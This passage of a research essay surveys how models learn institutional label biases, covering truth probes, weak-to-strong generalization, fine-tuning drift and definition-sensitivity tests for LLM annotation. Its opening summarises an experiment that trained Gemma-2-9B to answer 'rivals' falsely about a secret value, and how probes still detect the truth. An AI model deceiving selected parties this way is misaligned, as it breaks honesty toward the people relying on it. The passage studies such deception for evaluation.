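In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe trained on them could track either the truth or the model's output. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in a model's middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, while probes in the last layers sometimes tracked the output instead.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes an extreme case of the same problem. In the experiment, a model's instructions contain a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave every rival in the test a false answer. A probe on the final layer, trained only on conversations with allies, then scored an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so its ranking was almost exactly backwards.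 But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as its label, scored 1.000 on the same internal activity, so the low score alone doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

The first probe failed because the true value and the expected answer are always identical with allies, so its training data could not determine which one it measured. In another of Jayabahu's tests, two probes that were both perfect with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. His results are limited because the better probe for Gemma had about twice as many training examples as the other. Since the secret value appears in the prompt, that probe may also have detected a stored copy of the text rather than a conclusion the model had reached.

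A developer studying the army's model might likewise train a probe on the clearest cases, such as uniformed fighters and small children. The army's rule labels all of them correctly, so the probe could be measuring either the rule or the truth. To tell which, the developer needs trusted labels for some of the people the army mislabels. The well-diggers whom Amnesty International identified near Gobanle might work, but only if the developer accepts Amnesty's account over AFRICOM's.

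This need for trusted examples is the main limit of probes. Outside evidence can sometimes supply them when the question is factual, such as whether a man was fighting, but not when the dispute is about what "militant" means, as with the man who cooked for an armed group. A probe trained on one side's answers would measure that side's definition. Separate probes for facts that both sides accept as relevant, such as whether he carried a weapon or took orders, would be more useful.

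*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about probes for truth. Their labels reflect what people know about the world, so a probe may capture the labelling choices rather than what the model itself represents as true. The paper also points out that a probe with only two possible answers has no category for statements that are neither true nor false, and can classify them with high confidence. A probe for "militant" could classify the cook just as confidently.

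A probe may even compute the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to find the first digit of the correct sum in models that sometimes gave the wrong total. The probes succeeded only in the deeper layers, which suggests that they weren't simply adding the numbers, since they could have done that wherever the numbers were readable. Even so, the paper concludes that the evidence does not fully establish that the models cleanly represented the right answer.

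Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels by looking for a pattern in the model's activity that gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation. In Mallen and colleagues' hardest test, it recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the questions. It still needed some labelled examples to determine which end of the scale meant "true". Searching for opposite scores also doesn't single out the truth here, because "the army would call him a militant" and "the army would not call him a militant" are opposites too.

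*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate personality inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of using an outside probe. Its reports could be easier to read, but someone would still need cases with known answers to check whether the personality was reporting the truth or the army's rule.

### Copying a weaker labeller's mistakes

Probes leave the model's answers as they are. OpenAI researchers asked instead whether the answers themselves might come out better than the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They summarised the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

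gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here the supervisor is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If their accuracies are 60, 75 and 90 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60 per cent and recover none of the gap.

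Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered from almost zero to more than 40 per cent, depending on the supervisor. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10 per cent.

The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. They often agreed with a supervisor on more questions than it had answered correctly. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of questions and its student agrees with it on 80 per cent, the student must be repeating its errors on at least 10 per cent. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the wrong labels more closely, even before it had seen the whole dataset once. Burns and colleagues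 note that with unlimited data, ordinary fine-tuning should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly.

Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty reproducing the mistakes of smaller models, and their initial experiments indicated that students improve on their supervisors more when the errors are hard to imitate. This isn't reassuring for institutional labels, because an error like "count every unidentified man as a militant" is very easy to imitate.

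Burns and colleagues warn that a large model may be more likely to imitate its supervisors' errors when the supervisors are humans rather than a smaller model. Its pretraining data may contain nothing that helps it imitate a small model's errors, but it contains a great deal about how people judge things. The data probably also includes armies' press releases and the news stories based on them, so the same concern applies to armies' judgements.

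Their best remedy for the language tasks was an extra term in the loss function that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The remedy depends on the model having a sound concept before fine-tuning. Press reports of drone strikes in Pakistan mostly relied on anonymous officials, so a model's earlier concept of a militant may already be heavily influenced by official counts. If so, making the model more confident would strengthen its bias towards the official definition.

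Later work has examined systematic errors more directly. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that earlier studies generally assumed clean data, although supervisors and datasets often have biases linked to demographic groups. It analyses mathematically when such biases prevent the student from improving, and proposes a correction. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds, within its own mathematical framework, that if the model's earlier training and the new labels are both biased, mixing them generally cannot produce estimates that approach the truth as the data grows. It offers another procedure with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical.

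### When economics answers change other opinions

A model could imitate every label correctly and still change in ways the labels don't cover. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. The answers were right-leaning in one version of the data, left-leaning in another and balanced in a third. All the answers were in dry academic prose and contained nothing that a content filter would remove. Another language model then judged the political lean of the fine-tuned models' answers on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment.

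The average shift was 0.19 to the right after right-leaning training and 0.17 to the left after left-leaning training. A more ordinary dataset of 50 answers to workplace questions, written from a progressive human-resources consultant's point of view, moved the model nearly as far, 0.15 to the left.

Several checks support the finding. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly shifted, and a multiple-choice version without a judge gave the same pattern. The researchers also put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt. This produced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other subjects, particularly for the right-leaning examples. Fine-tuning therefore did more than prompt views that the model already associated with each other.

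Other results are weaker. With the smaller model Gemma-3 12B, the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an established set of opinion-poll questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. When an equal amount of ordinary assistant data was mixed in, the right-leaning model still shifted significantly in only two of the ten subjects, though the left-leaning one did in all ten.

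The model trained on balanced answers is the most informative control. It too moved to the right of the original model. On prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, the balanced and right-leaning models had the same average score, 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the original model. Some of the apparent extremism must therefore have come from fine-tuning on academic economics, whatever its slant. But when the researchers asked the models directly what they thought of various groups and topics, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28 per cent of the time and the balanced model never did. This difference is much better evidence than the average scores that the right-leaning model had absorbed an outlook.

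### From written answers to bare labels

Institutional labels are usually a word or two long, whereas the economics answers were whole paragraphs of argument. The style of those answers contributed to the shifts, which became smaller when Graham and colleagues rewrote the same content in a chatbot's usual tone. A bare label has no tone and gives no reasons, so the model can learn an outlook only from which cases receive which label.

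The experiment closest to training on bare labels is in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026). Terry trained two versions of a model to reply with only a team's name when asked for their favourite sports team. One version learned 98 teams from coastal American states, and the other learned 99 teams from the South. He expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. He tested this with nine questions chosen in advance, such as how much the model supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9.

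Both models changed considerably, and in much the same way. Before fine-tuning, the model was almost certain to give gay marriage a 9. Afterwards, both versions occasionally gave it a 1. They also supported both gun rights and abortion rights more than the original model did. Because the two versions were alike, the regional slant of the data can't explain most of the change. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to state opinions, which the original usually said it didn't have, or may have become less coherent. When asked to explain their unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense.

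Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) found a similar general effect in a larger study, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained three models towards each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and measured how the other traits changed. Those traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the target. Some of the change, which they call drift, was the same whichever trait they targeted. In one model, drift partly reversed the training that had made it an assistant. This might explain why Terry's models became more likely to give opinions, although he used a different model. The side effects were also hard to predict. For instance, training for cooperation made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

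Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found more regularity when they looked at one behaviour at a time. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed approximately this relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

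Φ⁻¹ is a standard statistical function that stretches rates near 0 and 100 per cent, and α and β are constants for each pair of subjects. A single line often fitted all five models. Common ways of restraining training, such as limiting the size of the changes, hardly altered β. But unsafe advice spread less when the researchers trained only a model's last three layers, with a β for home repairs of 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Flattery spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers they trained. Nobody knows whether an army's outlook would behave more like unsafe advice or like flattery.

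On this evidence, training on labels alone is likely to change a model's opinions less, and less predictably, than training on written answers would. The risk is greater if the developer also trains on the labellers' reasons, such as moderators' notes on why each post broke the rules, because these are much more like the economics answers.

A direct test would take fairly few resources. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a model on an army's reports with the army's own labels and another on the same reports with labels corrected using outside evidence, then ask both copies about prison sentences and immigration. Any consistent difference would be due to the army's rule, since the reports would be identical. A third copy, trained on the reports with the army's labels shuffled, would show how much fine-tuning alone changes the model.

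## Testing whether a model applies the definition it is given

Developers can get labels from a language model without fine-tuning it. They put a definition of "militant" or "terrorism" in the prompt with a text, and ask whether the text fits the definition. The answers often become a dataset, and sometimes the training labels for a smaller classifier. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) cites a review of 103 papers on language models in social science, 88 per cent of which recommended using the models to label data.

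A human annotator asked to find "protests" will soon ask whether a strike counts, or how many people must take part, and the researcher then has to decide. A language model returns a plausible label even when the definition leaves these questions open. Research projects answer them differently. ACLED, a widely used dataset of political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes, while the coding scheme CAMEO includes strikes and implicitly allows a single protester.

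A model may rely on the concept of a protest it learned in pretraining even when the prompt contains a full definition. The concept and the definition lead to the same label for most texts, so agreement with human labels doesn't show which one the model used. An evaluator can learn more by changing the definition and checking whether the model's labels change too.

### Competing definitions and paraphrases

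Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, did this in four steps:

1. Collect several definitions of one concept that researchers have seriously defended, and write a prompt for each. The prompts are identical except for the definition.
2. Paraphrase at least one definition, changing its wording but not its rule.
3. Have the same model label the same texts with every prompt.
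4. Count how often the labels differ between competing definitions, and how often they differ between wordings of the same definition.

The paraphrases serve as a control, because language models sometimes change their answers after trivial changes to a prompt. For any two prompts d and d′:

disagreement(d, d′) = (texts labelled differently with d and d′) / (texts labelled with both)

Definition sensitivity is the average disagreement over all pairs of competing definitions. The paraphrase floor is the average disagreement over all pairs of wordings of the same definition.

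Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 reports on people killed in air strikes and asks it to identify the civilians, first using ODNI's definition and then using Airwars'. If 300 labels change, definition sensitivity is 30 per cent. If rewording ODNI's definition without changing its meaning changes 80 labels, the floor is 8 per cent. The gap of 22 percentage points is evidence that the model responded to the meaning of the definitions, not just their wording.

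Mamaev and colleagues tested six concepts, with four or five definitions of each. They used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models could answer "include", "exclude" or, if the text lacked a fact the definition required, "indeterminate". Each cell below gives definition sensitivity followed by the paraphrase floor, in per cent.

| Concept | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
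|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

Sensitivity was 1.8 to 7.0 times the floor in all 18 cases. For terrorism, changing the definition altered two to three times as many labels as rewording it did.

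The terrorism figures would probably be lower for ordinary news. The researchers reused their assassination articles, which they had chosen partly because different definitions of assassination were likely to produce different labels for them. The floor also includes some inconsistency unrelated to wording. When the researchers gave Sonnet the same prompt twice on a small sample of assassination texts, 12.2 per cent of its labels changed, about the same share as after a paraphrase.

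### The shooting of a general

One of the articles reports that gunmen shot dead a senior army general outside his home, and that a newly formed militant group claimed responsibility online. All three models labelled the attack as terrorism when given a definition by Weinberg and colleagues, but not when given Schmid's.

The definitions differ on who can be a victim. Weinberg and colleagues do not distinguish combatants from non-combatants. Schmid states that the main direct victims of terrorism are generally civilians rather than armed forces. Whenever a model excluded the attack, its stated reason was the general's military role.

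The models clearly used the definition here, but they may not have used it correctly. "In general" allows for exceptions, and someone could argue that a military general at home is one. The models treated a statement about typical victims as a strict requirement, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn that requirement without the qualifier "in general".

This pair of terrorism definitions also disagreed most often, on 58.1 per cent of texts for Gemma, 27.0 per cent for Qwen and 52.3 per cent for Sonnet.

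The default rule for "indeterminate" answers can greatly change the resulting labels. Gemma gave that answer for between 17.1 and 71.2 per cent of the texts, depending on the definition of terrorism. For protest, its highest rate was 63.2 per cent, with a definition from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, and it classified only 9.1 per cent of the texts as protests under that definition. A developer who needed yes-or-no labels could therefore report that anything from 9.1 to 72.3 per cent of those texts described protests, depending on how the uncertain ones were counted.

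### A revised protest rule

The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, narrowed its definition of a protest between 2021 and 2024. The 2024 definition no longer covers labour strikes or the pickets of striking workers. One test text describes dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike over staffing and pay. All three models counted the picket as a protest under the 2021 definition but not under the 2024 definition, citing the exclusion of workers' pickets.

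| | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts included, 2021 rule | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |
| Texts included, 2024 rule | 61.3% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Changes from include to exclude | 264 | 284 | 309 |
| Changes from exclude to include | 10 | 8 | 14 |

This is a good test because a stricter rule should predictably remove protests and add hardly any. Nearly all the changes between "include" and "exclude" were removals.

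Sonnet's total fell by only 1.7 percentage points even though it excluded the most texts. The figures imply that about 240 more texts moved from "indeterminate" to "include" than the other way, which a stricter rule does not obviously explain. The total alone might suggest that the revision barely affected Sonnet's labels, so an institution that revises its rule should compare the old and new labels for each text.

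### Why hate speech scored low and fake news high

Hate speech had the lowest definition sensitivity, at 2.9 to 5.0 per cent. The texts were a random sample of online comments, and no model classed more than 3.3 per cent of them as hate speech under any definition. Two definitions that each include at most 3.3 per cent of the texts can disagree about at most 6.6 per cent, leaving aside the indeterminate ones. A low score can therefore result from a sample with few cases on which the definitions could differ, so it does not show that researchers agree about what hate speech is or that the models ignored the definitions.

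Sonnet's 61.0 per cent for fake news is misleading for a different reason. The texts were single-sentence claims, without the facts about the publisher that some definitions require. Sonnet received them in twelve batches of up to 50 and tended to give every text in a batch the same label. With one definition it excluded nearly every text, and with two others it labelled nearly every text "indeterminate". With the fourth, by Lazer and colleagues, it labelled four batches indeterminate and excluded the other eight.

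These blocks are enough to produce the score. The labels from the two definitions that gave "indeterminate" match almost completely, and both sets differ from the first definition's labels on almost every text. The fourth definition's labels differ from the first's on about a third of the texts and from the other two sets on about two-thirds. The average disagreement over the six pairs is about 61 per cent, although Sonnet hardly distinguished one claim from another. When the researchers reran one of the four indeterminate batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to "exclude".

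The other two models scored 17.2 and 14.3 per cent on the same claims. An evaluator can catch this problem by checking how many different labels each prompt produces, and by labelling texts one at a time or in a different order.

### Elephants, neutral names and reversed codebooks

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, devised seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook and applied them to models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each test makes a change after which the correct answer is known. The main codebook sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, such as riot and assassination.

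The easiest tests check whether a model returns only permitted labels and can name a category when given its exact definition. Three of the four models did well on these. A harder test adds a note that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present. The two models given this test did poorly.

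Halterman and Keith also replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and then attached the original names to the wrong definitions. The models did worse in both cases, which suggests they had been relying on the names. In another experiment, Halterman and Keith removed parts of the codebook one at a time. After they had removed the clarifications and examples, also removing the definitions improved Mistral-7B's score.

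He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, used a scheme that sorts what one political actor does to another into 15 categories. The scheme relies on fine distinctions, so an activist who announces a hunger strike is coded as threatening the authorities, one who begins it as protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations as yielding.

Averaged over four models, macro-averaged F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.457 when the instructions gave only category names to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21.2 per cent of the answers on a sample of 312 texts. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed the changed answers.

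The models still scored 0.566 on F1, weighted by category size, when the codebook used neutral names and short definitions, but only 0.105 when it swapped the names. In one example, the codebook gave the name "aid" to the definition of a threat. Given a text about North Korea threatening to shell a Christmas tree, a model answered "threaten" instead of "aid".

He and colleagues admit that, in this test, they renamed the codebook's entries but not every reference to the old names. The instructions still said, for example, that a protest making a demand should be labelled "PROTEST", and some definitions referred to other categories by their original names. A model that gave the old label might have been relying on the word's usual meaning or following an instruction they had forgotten to change, and there is no way to tell which from the low score.

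### Old labels in new prompts

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* and counted separately how often a model's answer matched the new definition and how often it matched the dataset's original label. They used Halterman and Keith's three codebooks, which cover American protests, Pakistani violence and party manifestos. The table compares a small model with a much larger one on the same 200 texts from each dataset.

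| Dataset | Mistral-7B, new definition | Mistral-7B, original label | Llama-3.3-70B, new definition | Llama-3.3-70B, original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 16.5% | 56.0% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Pakistani violence | 6.0% | 15.5% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 3.0% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The remaining answers matched neither label. On every dataset, both models kept the original label more often than they adopted the new one. This test probably shares the flaw in He and colleagues' experiment, because entries in the Pakistani codebook mention other categories by name and Mishra and colleagues left their text unchanged.

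The fine-tuning results depend less on that flaw, since the comparison uses the same prompts before and after training. Fine-tuning two small models on the original labels increased agreement with those labels in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the new definitions clearly rose in only one combination, by 2 points.

Halterman and Keith had earlier raised Mistral-7B's score on the Pakistani codebook from 0.53 to 0.82 by fine-tuning it with the codebook in the prompt. When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data, its agreement with the original labels rose by 29 points, but its agreement with the new definitions did not measurably change. In the earlier study, too, the model may have learned to reproduce past labels without getting better at reading the codebook.

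Examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Developers often add a few labelled texts similar to the one the model has to label. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a new name but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral scored about 0.02 against the new scheme. When they relabelled the examples to match, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70. A platform that removes a group from its designation list and rewrites its prompt could therefore keep getting the old decisions if the prompt still contains posts that reviewers labelled under the old list.

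### Why the findings differ

Mamaev and colleagues found that labels depend on the definition, while the other studies found that models relied on familiar names. Part of the difference is probably the age and size of the models. The models in Halterman and Keith's study and in He and colleagues' study date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 12 billion parameters, although He and colleagues' paper appeared in 2026. The three models in the definition-sensitivity study are much newer. Llama-3.3-70B is larger than Gemma or Qwen but still mostly kept the original labels, so size alone does not solve the problem. None of these studies gave the swapped-name test to a model as recent as Sonnet 5.

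The tasks also differ in how far the definitions depart from ordinary usage. Schmid's and Weinberg's definitions are both recognisable accounts of terrorism, so a model can follow either without giving up the word's ordinary meaning. Calling a threat "aid" requires it to ignore what "aid" ordinarily means. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberately wrong definitions instead of disputed ones, and concluded that models' use of definitions is "neither guaranteed nor consistent". GPT-4 declined to answer when given plainly incorrect definitions of logical terms. On a hate speech dataset, swapping the definitions lowered GPT-4's score from 0.42 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but left Mistral-7B's at 0.05.

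Definition sensitivity measures whether labels change, but a label can change for the wrong reason. Mamaev and colleagues used one pair of definitions that allows a check. The first, from the Global Terrorism Database, counts both attempted and successful assassinations, and the second counts only successful ones, so any text that meets the second must also meet the first. The models applied the broader definition consistently to 90.4 to 95.5 per cent of the texts they had included under the stricter one, and contradicted themselves on the rest.

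The results suggest that recent models usually respond to a reasonable definition, with a noticeable rate of error. There is much less evidence that they will follow one that departs sharply from ordinary usage, as institutional definitions sometimes do. One example is a rule that counts every unidentified man as a militant. To find out whether a model applies this rule, a developer would need to test it directly, using reports that differ only in whether anyone had identified the man.

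He and colleagues' result suggests a second control, for the order of categories. Order could not matter in Mamaev's prompts because each contained only one definition. For a long codebook, an evaluator should measure how many labels change when the entries are reordered, and treat a change of definition as important only if it has a clearly larger effect than either reordering or rewording.

### Definitions of hate speech

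Studies of hate speech show why accuracy is a poor test of whether a model follows a definition. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 definitions into 14 elements, such as who the target is and whether hate can be implicit. They combined these elements into new definitions and tested three models on three datasets. Flan-T5 did better with a definition than without one, but Llama 3 did best without one on two of the datasets.

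Individual clauses in a definition sometimes had the intended effect. Without a definition, Mistral misclassified 34.8 per cent of a group of harmless texts that resemble hate speech. It misclassified 23.3 per cent when the definition excluded attacks on someone's personality or opinions, and 28.4 per cent with a definition that instead included a warning about implicit hate speech.

*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested models built to choose between set answers using written criteria. Across four datasets, adding the dataset's own definition to the prompt changed between 2.8 and 28 per cent of these models' decisions. Hate speech made up 24 to 69 per cent of the datasets, far more than in Mamaev's sample, which may help explain why so many more labels changed. The study compared prompts with and without the definition but had no paraphrase control, so the extra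 wording may have caused some of the changes.

The changes often did not bring the models closer to the human labels. The 28 comparisons also included a model trained specifically to apply written policies. Agreement rose significantly in eight comparisons, fell significantly in eight and did not clearly change in twelve. In one case, the definition corrected 7 per cent of a model's answers and changed 14 per cent from right to wrong.

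A fall in agreement could mean that the model misread the definition, or that it applied the definition faithfully and the original annotators had not. For one dataset, Paschalides and colleagues had to use a definition from an earlier study because the dataset's creators had not confirmed exactly which definition they had used.

### When the codebook is at fault

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) offers a way to tell these explanations apart. An evaluator finds the categories where the model and the human labels disagree most, then reads five to ten of the disputed texts alongside the codebook. If the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model made a mistake. If it clearly supports the model, the human label is suspect. If the rule is ambiguous but the existing concept still determines the label, the evaluator can clarify the wording. Otherwise, someone has to decide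 what the category should include.

Tai and Li tried this on the Pakistani codebook and on one about politicians claiming credit for European summits. In both cases, clarifying the wording made the errors they had targeted less common in new texts.

The second codebook also shows that much of a counting rule can remain unwritten. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many borderline cases in discussion without recording the answers. A language model given the published codebook would lack those answers too. An army's analysts may also share habits that no document describes.

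### Correct definitions and classifiers without prompts

Definition sensitivity cannot show which of two definitions is right, because swapping them gives the same score. Mamaev and colleagues therefore make no claim about whether any text really describes terrorism or a protest.

In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith distinguish errors in applying a definition from errors in the definition itself. Their simulations show that better models cannot remove errors in the definition, and that statistical corrections based on experts' labels cannot either, because the experts work from the same faulty definition.

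The method also works only if the model's prompt contains a definition that can be changed. A classifier like Meta's, trained on reviewers' decisions, has no written definition to replace. Tests on other datasets change the texts as well as the definition, which mixes the two effects, and probes need trusted examples.

An evaluator could ask people to label the same posts under several candidate definitions and see which set of labels the classifier matches best. This would work only if the candidate definitions included the rule the classifier had learned. A written policy is easy to include, but a default that reviewers applied out of habit would be missing unless the evaluator already suspected it.

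## Checking labels and models against outside records

An evaluator who suspects an unwritten default can look for it by finding out what happened in some of the labelled cases. This requires outside records, which are evidence about those cases gathered independently of the institution, such as witness interviews, medical files or surveys. Outside records are expensive, so developers usually start with checks that need only the dataset, but a model that has learned the institution's rule tends to pass those checks.

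### Why the usual checks pass

A held-out test can miss labelling errors because its labels come from the same rule as the training labels. For example, RVL-CDIP, a widely used benchmark, contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that seven student volunteers reviewed every label over about two years. The review found about 10.5 per cent of the labels wrong, with the same kinds of mistake in the training and test data.

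In the test set, 54 pages are placeholders for a missing image, and the dataset labels 43 of them "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 pages as advertisements. The ordinary test counts 43 of those answers as correct. The best published score on the benchmark is 98.8 per cent, which a model can reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels.

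Fairness checks that use Y', the institution's label, have the same error. Suppose a model flags 100 men as militants in each of two provinces, and 90 are fighters in the first but only 50 in the second. If the army labels all 200 as militants by default, an auditor using those labels will find the flags 100 per cent accurate in both places and conclude that the model treats the provinces equally.

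*ABCFair* (2024) compared methods for making a model treat groups more equally, using a dataset about school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. All the methods were trained on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the biased labels but more accurate when tested against the unbiased ones, and the methods that had looked best on the first test did worse on the second. This is only one dataset, but it shows that the choice of test labels can reverse the ranking of the methods.

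Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, flipped some of the training labels of disadvantaged groups in seven datasets and left the test labels unchanged. Label bias did more harm than having too few examples from those groups, a problem that gets more attention. But the test labels still contain any bias that was in the original data. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, one of the seven datasets, the "unbiased" outcome is still arrest.

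### Tools that look for mislabelled examples

Software for finding wrong labels relies on assumptions about what they look like. According to Goswami and colleagues, many tools assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, and others assume that cases with similar features share a true label. Under a default rule, similar cases share a wrong label, so the errors don't stand out.

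Larson and Leach reviewed every label and found 11.8 per cent of the test labels wrong or doubtful. They could therefore measure how many bad labels were missed by confident learning, a method that flags a label when a trained model confidently predicts a different one. Confident learning estimated that between 2.0 and 6.0 per cent of the test labels were bad, depending on the model, and caught between 10.5 and 22.8 per cent of the bad labels. The most accurate of the 11 models caught the fewest, probably because it had learned the dataset's conventions best.

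The tool was still better than chance, since 40 to 57 per cent of the pages it flagged had bad labels. It can therefore help a developer find some errors with little effort, but a low count of flagged pages is poor evidence that few errors exist. The tool did particularly badly on pages labelled "letter". Nearly a third of those pages were mislabelled, and it caught about one in eight of the errors. About half of these mislabelled pages fitted none of the 16 categories, and most of the rest were memos.

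*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that uses more of the model's internal information. It calculates which of a network's parameters each training example would change, and in what proportions, then compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. It flags an example if the fit improves when the example is given another class's label. The method works even after a model has memorised its wrong labels. In one set of photographs, annotators had mislabelled 39.4 per cent of the audited images. By the end of training, the model's predictions disagreed with only 0.6 per cent of the labels, but the method flagged 28.9 per cent of them, and 97 per cent of its flags were right.

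Li and colleagues tested the method on mistakes by human annotators, on labels from web searches, and on two kinds of artificial error. The first kind moved labels to a random class, and the second moved 40 per cent of a class to one similar class, such as "deer" to "horse". The second kind is closer to an institution's bias, but the researchers chose the 40 per cent at random, so most deer kept the right label and the average pattern for "deer" was still mostly correct.

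The web labels came from a mechanical rule that labelled each food picture according to the search that found it. The method flagged 13.1 per cent of these labels, although 19.2 per cent were wrong, and about a quarter of its flags were mistaken. Even with this rule, the errors probably covered many sorts of picture rather than one recognisable group. The method was also weaker on errors that people easily make. In a set with 100 classes, it caught 28 per cent of the confusions between closely related classes, such as two kinds of tree, and 54 per cent of the others. On text, where true error rates were close to 40 per cent, it usually flagged between 1 and 12 per cent of the labels once the model had memorised them.

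None of these tests covers a consistent rule such as the army's default in the example of the thousand deaths. In that record, 300 women and children but only 30 men are labelled "civilian". A wrongly labelled civilian man would probably fit his wrong label better than the label "civilian", because the method would be comparing him mostly with women and children. It might well flag the 30 cleared men instead, as simpler tools would.

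A label-error tool has a better chance of finding a bias that affects one group if another group's labels are sound. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, adapted confident learning to this situation for outlines drawn on images. In one experiment, they shrank the outlines only on photographs of women. Their correction method requires knowing which group has the better labels. When nobody knows, they suggest choosing the group whose labels are easiest for the model to fit, though they warn that those cases may just be easier. An army that did this could choose the wrong group. If investigators clear some men in the towns and none in the villages, the village labels are easier to fit because every man there keeps the default label.

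### Re-investigating a random sample

The most direct check is to establish the facts in a random sample of cases:

1. Obtain a list of every case that has the label, and draw cases from it at random.
2. Ask investigators outside the institution to settle each one from other evidence, preferably without seeing the label.
3. Record each case as right, wrong or unsettled, and keep the unsettled cases in the total.
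4. Report the share of wrong labels with a margin of error.

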